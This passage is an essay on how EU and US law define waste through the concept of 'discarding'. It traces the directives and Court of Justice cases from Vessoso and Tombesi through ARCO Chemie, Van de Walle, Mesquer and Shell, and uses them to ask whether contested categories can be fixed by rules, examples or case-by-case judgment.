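# The Legal Definition of Waste and What It Shows About Specifying Contested Categories

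## Why the law has to define waste

Waste law governs how people store, move, treat and get rid of material they no longer want. It covers household rubbish, but much of the litigation concerns industrial leftovers such as scrap metal, used oil and excavated soil. In the European Union and the United States, its duties apply only to things that legally count as waste, and legislators in both places based the definition on the act of discarding. Since the 1970s, courts have had to work out what counts as discarding.

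A factory has two identical drums of solvent in its yard. It will use one next week, but it has no use for the other and has arranged for a contractor to take it away. If either drum leaks into the groundwater, the damage will be the same. Yet the first drum is stock, which the factory can keep or sell under the ordinary law on chemicals, while the second is waste, and the firm that treats it will normally need a permit. If the danger lies in the solvent, a law that distinguishes between the drums looks arbitrary.

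The English barrister Stephen Tromans explains the difference by the owner's incentives. Someone who owns useful material has a reason to look after it, because a leak costs them money. Someone who owns worthless material has a reason to get rid of it as cheaply as possible, which may mean dumping it in a ditch. A spill does the same harm in either case, but the owner of worthless material is more likely to let one happen. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, reasoned similarly in *Porr Bau* (2022), a dispute over soil from Austrian building work. It described an object that is no longer of any use to its holder as a burden, and saw a risk that the holder would dump it or dispose of it in some other uncontrolled way.

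The law itself adds to this temptation. Under the "polluter pays" principle, the holder bears the cost of proper disposal, so every safeguard that makes lawful disposal more expensive also makes dumping more attractive, and the authorities need records and inspections to prevent it. The incentive argument justifies a line between the two drums, but it doesn't determine where the line falls when a material is worth only a little, or worth something only to somebody else. Worth is a matter of degree, and it changes with prices and with who holds the material. In *Porr Bau*, the Court treated a financial advantage from re-use as a sign that a material is a genuine product, but it also insisted that goods with a commercial value can be waste.

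### What follows from the label

Once a substance counts as waste, an extensive regime of permits and taxes applies, as the Leuven lawyer van Calster noted in *Case Law* (2001). In the Austrian case, the builder faced a levy for contaminated sites if its clean soil was waste. The law firm CMS reports that its client, one of Britain's largest scrap-metal merchants, went to the High Court to find out which of its metals were waste, because the answer determined whether it needed a waste management licence.

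People also face prosecution over whether a material is waste. Bándi (2005), in *The Definition of Waste from a Legal Point of View*, recounts the trial of Italian hauliers who had carried materials for other people without authorisation. They argued that the materials could be reused and so were not waste. In England the authorities prosecuted a producer of what the charge called "condensate / residue". The trial judge at Stoke-on-Trent decided a preliminary point for the defendant, who went free. The Attorney General then referred questions about the meaning of discarding to the Court of Appeal, where Lord Woolf gave the judgment.

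The label also determines which other laws apply. The European Commission's *Guidance on the interpretation of key provisions of Directive 2008/98/EC on waste* explains that the EU's strict procedures for shipments across borders apply only to waste. The definition also helps to determine the scope of the laws on landfill and industrial emissions. REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, does not apply to waste. A holder whose material becomes waste therefore moves from one set of duties to another, usually a heavier one. The word also carries some stigma. Bándi observes that people commonly see waste as useless and a burden, and a buyer may well think of that meaning before the legal one.

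Two Swedish cases show how much classifying goods as waste can affect their owners' property rights. Two people each sent a container from Sweden, one bound for Cameroon and the other for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The contents included vehicles, tyres, electronic equipment, furniture, clothing and toys, according to EUWID's *ECJ clarifies property rights and responsibilities in illegal waste shipments cases*. The containers got as far as Belgium and Germany. Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, concluded that they held waste, some of it hazardous, and that the shipments were therefore illegal. When the senders did not bring the containers back, the agency did so itself and planned to send the contents for recovery, meaning recycling or some other useful treatment. The senders wanted their belongings returned, and a lower court agreed with them on that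 point because it found nothing in the EU's shipment regulation that let the agency treat the goods against their owners' wishes.

On 23 October 2025 the Court of Justice took the opposite view (joined cases C-221/24 and C-222/24). An authority that takes back an illegal shipment of waste must recover or dispose of it, even if the sender objects, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2025). If the authority handed the waste back, the sender might ship it illegally again, or nobody might treat it. The judges accepted that this limits the right to property, but held that protecting health and the environment justifies the limit. Torta and Toivonen, in *Preventing Circular Illegalities*, welcome the result. They find the regulation that replaced the old one in 2024 still not fully clear on the point, and argue that it must be read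 in light of the judgment.

The Court did not decide whether the vehicles and toys were waste, because the Swedish judges had not asked it to. Its ruling applies only if they were waste, which the senders disputed.

### The texts

The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, adopted its general directive on waste in 1975. The governments were concerned that differing national rules on disposal could distort competition. Their other aim, which they called the essential objective, was to protect human health and the environment from harm caused by waste. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 75/442/EEC of 15 July 1975 on waste* (1975) defined waste as anything that its holder "disposes of or is required to dispose of" under national law.

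The directive's definition of waste was close to circular, because it relied on the term "disposal", which the directive defined as, among other things, the collection, sorting, transport and treatment of waste. Disposal also included the operations needed to re-use or recycle waste, so a factory that sent its residues to a recycler was legally disposing of them. At the same time, the Council told the member states to encourage recycling. From the start, then, the same material could be both a danger to control and a resource to promote. These aims conflict, because a wide definition covers more of the people who might dump the material but also imposes permits and paperwork on those who would put it to use.

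The Council rewrote the core of the directive in 1991, reasoning that the Community needed common terminology and a definition of waste. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 91/156/EEC of 18 March 1991* (1991) defined waste as any substance or object, within sixteen listed categories, "which the holder discards or intends or is required to discard". The holder is whoever produced the waste or possesses it. "Discards" replaced "disposes of", so "disposal" could refer to a list of operations such as landfill and incineration, separate from a list of recovery operations. The definition now included the intention to discard and no longer referred to national law. The Council also widened the controls by requiring permits for firms that recover waste as well as those that dispose of it, subject to some exemptions, and by requiring professional collectors and dealers to register.

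The sixteen categories exclude nothing. They include off-specification products, expired products, contaminated materials and industrial residues, and the sixteenth covers "any materials, substances or products which are not contained in the above categories". Whether something is waste therefore depends entirely on the verb "discard". Bándi reads the sixteenth category as an admission of how poorly legal documents can fix the categories of waste.

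A codified version replaced the amended directive in 2006. *Directive 2008/98/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2008), which is now in force, repealed that version on 12 December 2010 (Farmer, 2012, *Waste Framework Directive*). The Parliament and the Council had both called for a clearer distinction between waste and non-waste, but the new directive kept the 1991 formula and did not define "discard". Dropping the sixteen categories made no practical difference. The directive also added separate tests for by-products, which are residues that the law treats as products from the outset, and for end-of-waste status, which material reaches when it stops being waste and becomes a product again. Later amendments did not change the formula, at least up to the European Union text of February 2024.

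The United States Congress had chosen nearly the same word on its own. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 21 October 1976, now part of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for public health law, defines "solid waste" as garbage, refuse, sludge from treatment plants and "other discarded material". Despite its name, the category includes liquids and contained gases. Hazardous waste is solid waste that, because of its quantity, concentration or characteristics, may contribute to deaths or serious illness or may pose a substantial hazard when mishandled. A material that nobody has discarded therefore falls outside the federal rules on hazardous waste, however poisonous it is. Congress did not mention the holder's intention in this definition, and it too left "discarded" undefined.

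### Who decides, and how

Most of the European judgments on these words are preliminary rulings, in which the Court of Justice answers a national court's questions about EU law. The national court suspends its case, sends its questions to Luxembourg, and decides the case itself once it has the answers. The Court of Justice may reword the questions, but it takes the facts as the national court reports them. In *Porr Bau*, for example, the judges explained what discarding means and remarked that the reported facts did not seem to show an intention to discard, since farmers had asked for the soil before anyone dug it up. They left the regional court in Styria to decide whether the builder had meant to discard it.

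The container bound for the Congo shows how such a case proceeds. Naturvårdsverket ordered the goods brought home in February 2022, and the lower court ruled on the order that May. It saw no need to ask whether the goods were waste, because the shipment regulation requires authorities to treat a shipment as waste if the two countries disagree about whether it is. The appeal court referred questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answered in October 2025. On 13 May 2026 the appeal court finally considered the sender's longstanding argument that everything was in good condition, that he had bought it in second-hand shops and through online advertisements, and that it was meant for children's homes and poor families in Africa. The vehicles had passed their inspections.

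The appeal court, Mark- och miljööverdomstolen (2026), could not match his receipts to the objects and had too little evidence of their condition, value and function. He had also packed a large number of mixed items in and around the vehicles without proper protection against damage. The court concluded that he had not shown that the goods were not waste, and it restored the agency's decision to have them recovered. Any doubt therefore counted against him, which matters a good deal when the definition is so open. If he had packed the container well and kept better paperwork, its contents might have counted as a gift.

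Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and the definition of waste contains both. A rule fixes its conditions before cases arise, while a standard states an aim or value and leaves its application to the decision-maker. In an example from the Commission's guidance, EU legislation requires holders to discard any oil that contains more than 50 parts per million of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. This is a rule that a laboratory can apply by testing the oil. Deciding whether somebody has discarded a container of used furniture calls for a standard, and the Commission, following the Court, advises officials to consider all the circumstances and to treat no single factor as conclusive. The words "required to discard" let legislators add rules to the definition, while "discards" and "intends to discard" remain standards.

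A rule is easy to apply and lets holders know in advance how the law will treat their material. But oil at 49 parts per million is hardly safer than oil at 51, and a fixed limit gives people a reason to dilute material until it falls below the limit. The 2008 directive bans this for hazardous waste. Courts can apply a standard according to the law's purpose in situations its drafters did not foresee, but holders may learn only from a judge whether their material was waste.

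Waste is a contested category, meaning that people dispute its boundary because they disagree about what the category is for. Someone who fears dumping will define waste broadly, and someone who wants materials back in use will define it more narrowly. The sender of a container may think first of his property. Fifty years of statutes and judgments on waste are enough to test three claims about the boundaries of contested categories.

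1. The boundary can be written down. With enough care, legislators could replace "discard" with conditions that settle cases before they arise.

2. The boundary can be learned from examples. Even if nobody can state the rule, someone who has studied enough decided cases could tell how the next one should come out.

3. The boundary can only be judged case by case. Rules and earlier decisions may help, but somebody has to weigh each situation as a whole against the purposes of the law.

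## Discarding and the owner's intention

Under the European definition, a thing is waste if its holder discards it, intends to discard it or is required to discard it. The European Commission describes these conditions as an action, an intention and a legal obligation. A company that hands material to a waste collector discards it. A plant operator intends to discard raw materials if the site's closure plan includes disposing of any stock that suppliers won't take back. A dealer with a stockpile of banned pesticides is required to discard it, even if he wants to keep it.

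The intention part of the definition lets the law apply before the holder discards anything. The time to inspect the factory's unwanted drum of solvent is while it is still waiting for the contractor, but an inspector cannot see what the holder intends. The Commission, following the Court's judgments, infers the intention from what the holder does, in light of the directive's aims, and calls this an objective test.

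### "Discard" in three languages

All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, but those of the waste directive use slightly different verbs. Where the English version has "discard", the French has "se défait", from "se défaire de", and the German has "sich entledigen". In *R (OSS Group Limited) v Environment Agency & Ors*, a case about recycled oil, the English appeal judge Carnwath (2007) suggested that "get rid of" might translate the French and German verbs better, and called the ordinary meaning of "discard" an imperfect guide.

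The choice of verb affects what counts as waste. English speakers discard what they regard as worthless, so a factory that sells its copper offcuts does not obviously discard them. But people also get rid of an old car by selling it, and a French speaker can use "se défaire de" for that sale. The German "entledigen" suggests relief from a burden, which someone may pay for or be paid for.

"Get rid of" is too wide on its own, because it would also cover a shopkeeper selling stock. Carnwath narrowed it with a summary from one of his earlier judgments, that the definition is generally concerned with materials that "have ceased to be required for their original purpose", usually because they are unsuitable, unwanted or surplus. This works well for a flat battery but less well for slag or sawdust, which never had an original purpose. All three verbs also describe something a person does, so none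 of them comfortably fits an accident. The French and German verbs are even reflexive, so that the holder rids himself of the thing.

### Resale value and industrial use

The Court of Justice got its first chance to interpret the definition in *Vessoso and Zanetti* (1990), according to the Belgian judge and law professor Lavrysen in *The Application of European Waste Law by the National Courts*. An Italian decree defined waste as anything abandoned or destined to be abandoned. The Italian hauliers in the case said that their cargo was reusable, and argued that a thing is not abandoned if somebody else will use it.

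The Court decided a companion case, *E. Zanetti and Others* (1990), on the same day. The hauliers in that case were carrying spent hydrochloric acid from a firm that had no more use for it to one that wanted it as a raw material. Galvanisers dip metal in the acid to strip off the oxidised parts before plating it with zinc. The acid eventually stops working, and getting rid of it costs more than buying it did, but makers of ferric chloride can still use it.

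Before the Court decides such a case, one of its Advocates General may give a public, non-binding opinion. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs*, Jacobs (1989) advised that the holder's intention was irrelevant. He reasoned that whether a substance threatens health or the environment is an objective matter, and that the acid was highly dangerous whether or not anybody had a use for it.

The Court agreed that reusable things can be waste, but it decided less about intention than Jacobs had proposed. In the ruling that Lavrysen quotes, it said only that the concept of waste does not presume that the holder intends to exclude all economic re-use by others. A galvaniser who knows, and even hopes, that someone will use the acid can therefore still be disposing of waste. In the companion case, the Court added that a national definition that excludes reusable things is incompatible with the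 directives.

Jacobs's argument from danger is too broad, because it also applies to fresh acid, which waste law does not regulate. He made much the same point himself seven years later, when the Danish government argued that every residue should count as waste, partly because an innocuous-looking residue may turn out to be dangerous. Jacobs (1996) replied in *Opinion of Advocate General Jacobs* that the same may be true of products, and that the directive does not regulate everything harmful. By then the Council had also added "intends" to the definition, so it was no longer possible to call intention irrelevant.

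The 1996 opinion concerned four more Italian prosecutions, which the Court decided together in *Euro Tombesi and Adino Tombesi* (1997). The owners of a marble firm had discharged rubble without authorisation. Another defendant was charged over pitch from oven filters, which was to be burned, and others were charged over olive residues. Anselmo Savini had transported copper offcuts, bits of cable and iron scrap, which a maker of electrical machinery had sold to a collector. The collector had an authorisation from the region of Marche, but Savini had none from Abruzzo, where the journey began.

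The defendants relied on a series of emergency decrees that the Italian government had renewed repeatedly since 1993. These put reusable "residues" under lighter rules than waste, and completely exempted any material quoted on a commodity exchange or in the official lists of the chambers of commerce. Savini also argued, more generally, that his scrap was a perfect substitute for raw copper or iron, and that a producer who handles a material as part of normal commerce does not discard it.

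The Court disagreed, holding that the system of control covers all objects and substances that owners discard, "even if they have a commercial value" and firms collect them commercially for recycling. The judges pointed to the structure of the amended directive, which encourages recovery and also requires permits for it. Recovery by definition yields something useful, so if reusable material had been exempt, the permit requirement would have applied to very little.

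In practice, too, a quoted price is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular load, because delivering it may cost more than the buyer will pay. One of the Italian judges had this worry about the decrees, which exempted residues without any guarantee that somebody would re-use them. Jacobs rejected even a presumption that a material with a recognised market is not waste.

It is less clear how much the ruling helped the Italian courts. The Court told them that something valuable can still be waste, but did not explain what makes something waste. Van Calster thought they may have been looking for more guidance than they got. Lavrysen could not see how the judgment helped settle the prosecutions, since a directive cannot by itself create obligations for an individual.

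The Court of Justice's *Inter-Environnement Wallonie ASBL v Région wallonne*, decided in December 1997, concerned another possible exception to the definition of waste. An order by the government of Wallonia, in Belgium, required permits for plants that treated toxic or dangerous waste, but not for a plant that formed "an integral part of an industrial production process". An environmental association asked Belgium's highest administrative court to annul the order, and that court asked the Court of Justice whether a substance inside such a process could be waste.

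The Court held that a substance can be waste even when it is part of an industrial production process. The judges said that the scope of "waste" depends on the meaning of "discard", which covers both disposal and recovery. The directive applies to a firm that treats its own waste where it produced it, so a substance can be waste before it leaves the factory. The directive also does not exempt an operation because it seems harmless. If the Court had accepted the Walloon exception, a manufacturer could have avoided needing a permit by moving the treatment plant onto its production line.

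But the Court also accepted that much of the material factories process is not waste. It insisted on a distinction between recovering waste and the normal industrial treatment of products, "no matter how difficult that distinction may be", but did not say how to draw it.

### Jacobs's proposal

In his opinion on *Tombesi*, Jacobs tried to define "discard" without relying on its ordinary meaning, which he thought would help little. The directive regulates both material that goes to disposal and material that goes to recovery, so he gave the verb a special meaning that covers both. In his view, to discard a thing is to consign it to one of the disposal or recovery operations that the directive lists, or to a similar one. An official would then ask where the material is going, and could largely ignore what its owner thinks of it.

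He illustrated this with a garage that fits new car batteries and sells the old ones to a company that regenerates the acid. The old batteries are waste because regenerating acids is on the list of recovery operations, even if the garage treats the sales as ordinary income and sets the price of new batteries with them in mind. A second-hand car sold to another driver is not waste, because the buyer goes on using it in its existing form without any recovery operation.

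Jacobs himself raised the objection that this moves the problem from "discard" to "recovery". Whether an operation is recovery depends on whether the material is waste, which depends on whether the operation is recovery. He also called the distinction between recovering waste and processing raw materials "somewhat fragile". A manufacturer may have to refine a natural raw material before using it, which nobody calls recovery. Another may adapt its process to use a residue directly, leaving no recovery step separate from ordinary production. The lists could not settle such cases, because they only record the operations that were common in practice.

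He avoided the circularity by giving up on a comprehensive definition and choosing "to work by example", comparing each new operation with those on the list. He expected national authorities to develop more detailed criteria, since people who got the answer wrong could face criminal penalties. A real merit of the proposal is that a haulier can find out more easily whether a load is going to an acid regenerator than whether somebody once "discarded" it.

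Van Calster considered Jacobs's approach the most coherent available, and thought the Court seemed to support it in both 1997 judgments. In *ARCO Chemie* (2000), however, the Court refused to infer discarding from the mere fact that a material undergoes a listed operation. The material's destination became one piece of evidence among others, and the definition again centred on the verb "discard".

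### Leaks, sewage and a shipwreck

The galvanisers and the machinery maker had decided to part with their material, but in 2004 the Court faced a case in which nobody had. Petrol had leaked from defective storage tanks at a Texaco filling station in Brussels. A manager ran the station, but Texaco leased the site, supplied the fuel and controlled the manager's bookkeeping. Texaco cleaned up part of the damage while denying liability. The regional authorities thought the work was incomplete and paid for more.

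Prosecutors charged Texaco Belgium and three of its senior staff, including the managing director, Paul Van de Walle, with abandoning waste. They used waste law because the Brussels region had no specific regime for cleaning up contaminated land, according to CMS's *The Van der Walle case on waste*. The trial court acquitted all the defendants. The appeal court doubted that unexcavated soil could be waste, and referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

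In *Paul Van de Walle and Others v Texaco Belgium SA*, the Court of Justice held that leaked petrol was waste, and so was the soil it had contaminated, even though that soil had not been excavated. According to the summary in ECOLEX, an environmental law database, the Court regards a residue as a burden that its holder seeks to discard if he does not want it and cannot economically re-use it without processing. The Court treated the petrol in the same way because, once mixed with soil and groundwater, it was of no use to anyone without processing.

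To reach this result, the Court had to read "discard" as including accidental loss. Texaco's customers wanted the petrol, and so did the station's manager until it escaped. The Court's phrase about a burden that the holder seeks to discard describes how the holder would feel about the petrol afterwards, not anything that anybody did. The definition of waste therefore no longer depended on what anyone had done or wanted. Conduct mattered only later, in deciding who was responsible for the waste, because Texaco would count as its holder only if the leak was attributable to its own behaviour.

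Lavrysen called the answer surprising, especially for countries that already had legislation on polluted soil. Another ECOLEX entry asked whether all contaminated land would now count as landfill and come under the strict EU landfill rules. CMS thought Britain might need new or amended powers under its waste legislation. But a journal annotation, *Case C-1/03, Paul Van de Walle* (2006), welcomed the analysis of "discard" and "holder".

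Legislators sided with the worried lawyers about the soil. The 2008 directive excludes land in its natural place, including unexcavated contaminated soil and buildings permanently connected with the land. Once somebody digs the soil up, the exclusion no longer applies, and the usual questions about whether it is waste return. But the legislators did not change the word "discard", so the Court's reasoning that something can be discarded by accident still applied to everything other than land.

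The Court had by then used the idea twice more. In *Thames Water* (2007), the Environment Agency was prosecuting an English sewerage company over untreated sewage that had escaped from its pipes. The Court held that the escape itself counted as the company discarding the sewage, even though it was accidental. The case is easier than the petrol leak in one way, since nobody had wanted the sewage and the households had already got rid of it on purpose.

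The oil tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany on 12 December 1999, and its cargo of heavy fuel oil washed up on the coast, including that of the small municipality of Mesquer. Mesquer sued companies of the Total group, which had sold the oil and chartered the ship, for the cost of the clean-up. The Court of Justice held in *Commune de Mesquer v Total France SA and Total International Ltd* (2008) that the oil was not waste when Total sold it as fuel, provided that a buyer could use it without further processing. After the wreck, the oil mixed with water and sediment and drifted ashore, and it became waste once nobody could use or sell it without processing it first.

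So the same oil was a product in the tank and waste on the beach, although no one had decided to discard it. Here "discard" meant little more than that the oil had escaped and become unusable. The "polluter pays" principle explains the result much better than the verb does. The Court said that letting those who had helped to cause the waste escape their financial obligations would frustrate this principle, even though the spill was unintentional. In later guidance, which does not bind the courts, the Commission inferred that oil from offshore drilling accidents is waste under the same conditions.

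### The returned diesel

The Shell case also began with an accident. A Shell company in the Netherlands sold a load of ultra-low-sulphur diesel to a Belgian buyer. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EU bunkering decision welcome* reports that remnants of MTBE, a petrol additive, had got into the diesel, and that its flashpoint, the temperature at which the vapour can ignite, no longer met the specification. The buyer asked Shell to take the load back. Shell refunded the price, according to the marine insurer Gard's *EU de-bunkered off-spec fuel is not waste*, and shipped the diesel to the Netherlands to blend and resell it.

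Dutch prosecutors treated the return journey as an unlawful shipment of waste. They had a good case on a literal reading, because the buyer had wanted to get rid of the diesel and it was going back for blending, which looks a lot like processing. Gard describes other criminal investigations, on the same theory, into fuel suppliers who had taken back rejected fuel that could be reconditioned and resold. Hydrocarbon Engineering adds that some ships' masters wanted to discard acceptable fuel merely because it technically qualified as waste.

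The Court of Justice rejected this reading in *Shell Nederland Verkoopmaatschappij BV and Belgian Shell NV* (2013). The buyer had returned the defective diesel to get its money back under the contract, not to dispose of it or have it recovered. Shell was not holding waste either, provided that it really intended to blend the diesel with another product and put it back on the market. The Court left it to the Rotterdam court that had referred the case to check whether Shell had that intention.

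"Discard" therefore had to have a narrower meaning than "get rid of", or the buyer would have discarded the diesel by returning it. It also had to take account of purpose, since the answer depended on what Shell meant to do next. The ruling can be reconciled with the earlier ones because the diesel could be sold as it was, for nearly the price of diesel that met the specification, while petrol in the ground and oil on a beach could not. But the language is very different. In *Van de Walle* the Court found discarding without looking for an intention, and nine years later it made the holder's real intention a condition of its answer.

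### Can intention carry the definition?

The argument that it cannot runs as follows:

1. Owners can misreport what they intend, and the cost of the waste regime gives them a reason to do so.

2. Accidents involve no intention to part with anything, yet the law treats what escapes as waste.

3. Someone who buys waste in order to recycle it intends to use it, yet it is still waste in their hands.

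Conclusion: The holder's intention cannot decide whether something is waste.

The first premise, that holders have reason to misreport their intentions, is plainly true. Jacobs remarked in 1996 that the Italian defendants wanted their materials classified as reusable residues in order to escape the decree under which they were being prosecuted. But this is a weak reason for abandoning intention. People accused of theft also misreport what they intended, and criminal courts still try to establish it, using conduct as evidence. Misreporting shows that a holder's word should not settle the matter, but not that the holder had no intention to discover. The premise is a stronger objection on administrative grounds, because an agency that must classify thousands of loads cannot hold a trial over each.

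Accidents are a more serious problem. If escaped sewage and the *Erika*'s oil are waste, a thing can become waste even if its holder never intended to discard it. A defender of intention could put these cases under the third limb, arguing that whoever spills oil is required to discard it, regardless of intention. This works where some other law already imposes a duty to remove the oil. Where the only such duty comes from waste law itself, the argument is circular, because the duty arises only if the oil is waste. Brussels had no separate law on contaminated land, which is presumably why the Court had to read "discards" so broadly. One could also say that the Court was wrong and that pollution law should deal with spills. The legislators partly agreed about land, but they left the Court's position on spills at sea and escaped sewage unchanged.

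The third premise raises the question of whose intention counts. The maker of ferric chloride wanted the acid, and the battery company wanted the batteries. If waste status depended on the current holder's wishes, a material would stop being waste when it was first sold to somebody with a plan for it, and a haulier on the way to a willing buyer would never be carrying waste. The law avoids this by letting waste status continue after a sale. Jacobs agreed with the French government that a residue which needs a recovery operation remains waste until somebody has recovered it. A defender of intention can accept this by saying that the first holder's intention makes the material waste and other conditions govern how it stops being waste, but intention then explains only how the status begins.

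Together, the premises show that something can be waste without its owner intending to discard it, and that a later holder's good intention does not remove its waste status. The Shell case is the best evidence that intention still matters. If a farmer had the same contaminated diesel, had no use for it and was looking for someone to take it away, his tank would differ from Shell's only in what the owner meant to do with the contents, as with the two drums of solvent.

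Tromans's argument about incentives gives the law a reason to treat them differently. On this view, intention matters because it helps predict how the holder will behave. That would also explain why the Court did not need to consider intention in the accident cases, since there was nothing left to predict once the material had escaped. The Court has never explained the two lines of cases together in quite this way, but this is probably the most charitable reading of them.

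Even so, the owner's intention doesn't explain every case. Jacobs had no doubt that the old batteries in his garage example were waste, yet the garage has a paying customer for them, has good reason to store them carefully, and no more wants to dump them than Shell wanted to dump its diesel. A flat battery has reached the end of its use as a battery, while Shell's diesel was still going to be sold as diesel, but that difference doesn't depend on what the garage owner intends.

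## Objective signs that something has been discarded

A holder's word cannot settle whether he is discarding something, so courts have to look at the surrounding facts. The Court of Justice (CJEU) considered which facts matter in *ARCO Chemie Nederland Ltd v Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer*, its June 2000 ruling on two Dutch disputes about materials that somebody wanted to burn as fuel. European courts still base their method on that ruling.

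### Two Dutch fuels

ARCO, a chemical manufacturer, made propylene oxide using catalysts that left molybdenum, a metal, in a stream of hydrocarbons. A separate plant extracted the molybdenum, leaving a residue that ARCO called LUWA-bottoms. ARCO compared the residue's energy content to that of first-grade coal and wanted to send 15,000 tonnes of it to Belgium as fuel for the cement industry. As a precaution, the company applied for permission to export waste, while maintaining that the residue was not waste. The Dutch environment minister did not object to the export but called the material waste, so ARCO challenged the decision.

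Epon, an electricity company, planned to burn wood from building and demolition sites at its power station in Nijmegen. The wood would arrive as chips, which Epon would turn into powder. Its specifications for suppliers excluded paint particles, glass and plastic, but allowed a limited amount of railway sleepers and creosoted wood. Local associations objected that this would let in wood containing carcinogens or substances that release dioxins when burned.

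Dutch case law at the time favoured ARCO, because it held that a residue was not waste if somebody could burn it as fuel in an environmentally responsible way without further processing. The Dutch Council of State, which was hearing both appeals, asked the Court of Justice whether such considerations mattered. It also asked whether burning a material for energy, which is on the directive's list of recovery operations, was enough to show that the holder had discarded it.

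The Court agreed with everyone who made submissions that undergoing a listed operation was not enough to show that a substance had been discarded. The list includes use as a fuel, which is also how gas and kerosene are used, and spreading on land to benefit agriculture, which is what farmers do with fertiliser. The Court thereby rejected Advocate General Jacobs's proposal, which Advocate General Alber had supported, as van Calster noted. It then considered the other circumstances that the Dutch judges had raised.

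| Circumstance | Weight the Court gave it |
|---|---|
| The material undergoes a listed recovery operation | Not enough to infer discarding |
| The way the holder uses it is a common way of recovering waste | May be evidence of discarding |
| People commonly regard the material as waste | May be evidence of discarding |
| It is a production residue, left over from making something else | May be evidence of discarding |
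| Nobody can envisage any use for it except disposal | May be evidence of discarding |
| Its composition does not suit the use | May be evidence of discarding |
| Its use calls for special environmental precautions | May be evidence of discarding |
| Somebody can burn it responsibly without substantial treatment | Irrelevant |

### Evidence, not conditions

The Court treated its indicators only as evidence that something has been discarded. An indicator makes discarding more likely, but other facts may outweigh it, and the Court left the national court to decide in light of all the circumstances. The indicators are neither sufficient conditions, which would make everything with a listed feature waste, nor necessary conditions, which would mean that nothing without that feature could be waste.

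Being a residue is evidence that something has been discarded, because people are more likely to want to get rid of things they did not set out to make. But it is neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition. A manufacturer may deliberately sell a residue as a by-product, which the Court later accepted is not waste. And as the Danish government pointed out, a company may discard a batch of its main product if the batch fails the company's own quality requirements.

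The Court also explained that a lack of other uses is evidence of discarding because it suggests that the holder acquired the material only to discard it, perhaps under an agreement with the producer. This partly explains how a buyer can be discarding something he has just acquired. A cement works that takes a residue because it needs fuel is in a different position from one that takes it because the producer pays to be rid of it, even if both burn it in the same kind of kiln.

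The CJEU called common opinion "irrelevant" given the directive's express definition, but then said that it may indicate the existence of waste. The two statements are consistent if the first is about what makes something waste and the second is about how to prove it. The Commission had objected that a test of common opinion would let the concept of waste vary between member states. Treating common opinion as evidence reduces that risk but does not remove it, because Dutch and Italian judges may still start from different evidence.

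Both companies relied heavily on the claim that burning the material would be environmentally sound. ARCO argued that the process would bind the remaining molybdenum permanently into the cement. The Court replied that discarded material can remain waste even if it is burned cleanly, just as burning an ordinary fuel dirtily does not turn it into waste. Clean burning matters later, when the authorities decide whether to authorise or encourage the use and how closely to supervise it. If a holder could avoid the waste regime by asserting that his process was clean, the authorities would lose the permit procedure in which they check such assertions.

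Environmental risk still matters to the test, however, because the need for special precautions counts as evidence of discarding. ARCO could fairly have asked why safety does not then count in the holder's favour. If needing precautions makes discarding more likely, needing none must make it at least slightly less likely. Counting danger but not safety is not strictly contradictory, since a plant can burn a hazardous residue responsibly by taking precautions. But the Court did not say how much it helps a holder if his material can be handled exactly like an ordinary fuel.

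### Which way the weighing leans

The Court told national judges weighing the indicators not to interpret "waste" narrowly, and to consider the directive's aim and avoid undermining its effectiveness. The rule against narrow interpretation follows from the directive's protective aim and from the EC Treaty, which called for a high level of protection based on precaution and prevention.

These instructions matter most when the evidence is balanced. A judge who mistakes a product for waste burdens its owner with unnecessary permits and paperwork. If the judge instead mistakes waste for a product, the material escapes supervision under waste law, and somebody may dump it. Under a precautionary approach, the second mistake is worse, so a doubtful material will tend to count as waste.

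However, the directive also aims to encourage recovery, which can favour the holder. Afval Circulair's *Afvalstof of Niet-Afvalstof* (2023), the Dutch government's guidance on whether a material is waste, reports that companies dislike the label because of the paperwork and the economic risks of working with waste. The ministry wants officials to make better use of the room European law gives them to avoid classifying materials as waste unnecessarily. A holder with good evidence can therefore appeal to the directive's purpose too, although the rule against restrictive interpretation still favours the authorities.

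### Why a state cannot presume waste away

EU law had no specific rules on how to prove that something is waste, so national courts apply their own rules of evidence. In *ARCO Chemie*, the Court held that a member state may choose how to prove discarding, but may not use a statutory presumption that excludes material meeting the directive's definition. For example, a legislature could not tell its courts to presume that any residue sold as fuel is a product, which would remove most such residues from the definition's scope without changing its wording.

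Italy tried something similar two years later, in a law about taxation, privatisation and pharmaceutical spending. The law's "authentic interpretation" of the verb "discard" defined it as disposing of material or putting it through one of the listed disposal or recovery operations. The law exempted residues that somebody actually re-used, as long as they either needed no treatment and caused no environmental harm, or needed only treatment that was not on the recovery list.

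The Commission sued and won in the CJEU's *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2007). The Court found the interpretation too wide because it covered everything that undergoes a listed operation, which would include kerosene. It was also too narrow because it left out material that the holder abandons without putting it through a listed operation. Italy had treated a piece of evidence as a necessary and sufficient condition, when it was neither. The judges added that the wording did not clarify the concept, because it had the same circularity that Jacobs had pointed out in his own proposal.

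The exemption for residues failed because re-use alone cannot be decisive. The Court accepted that a residue may be a by-product, but only if its re-use is certain, needs no prior processing and forms an integral part of the production process.

Italy complained that, on the Commission's reasoning, any clarification of "discard" would unlawfully narrow the directive. It also objected to presuming that everything is waste unless the holder shows otherwise, and wanted a positive list instead. The complaint has some force, since the ruling leaves national legislators little room to make the boundary more predictable. They may divide waste into categories to make it easier to manage, and may choose rules of evidence that do not leave waste outside the directive. It is less clear how the Court would treat a national rule that was too wide but excluded no waste, because its formal finding against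 Italy covered only the exclusions.

### A container of kettles and irons

The indicators in *ARCO Chemie* were designed for industrial fuels, which are very different from the goods Dutch inspectors found in February 2014 at Tronex, a wholesaler of leftover stock. Tronex was preparing to ship electric kettles, steam irons, fans and shavers to a buyer in Tanzania for a total of €2,396.01. Shops no longer stocked some of these appliances, and customers had returned others under guarantee. Most were in their original packaging, but some had no packaging. Notes on several boxes described defects, and some of the glass kettles were damaged.

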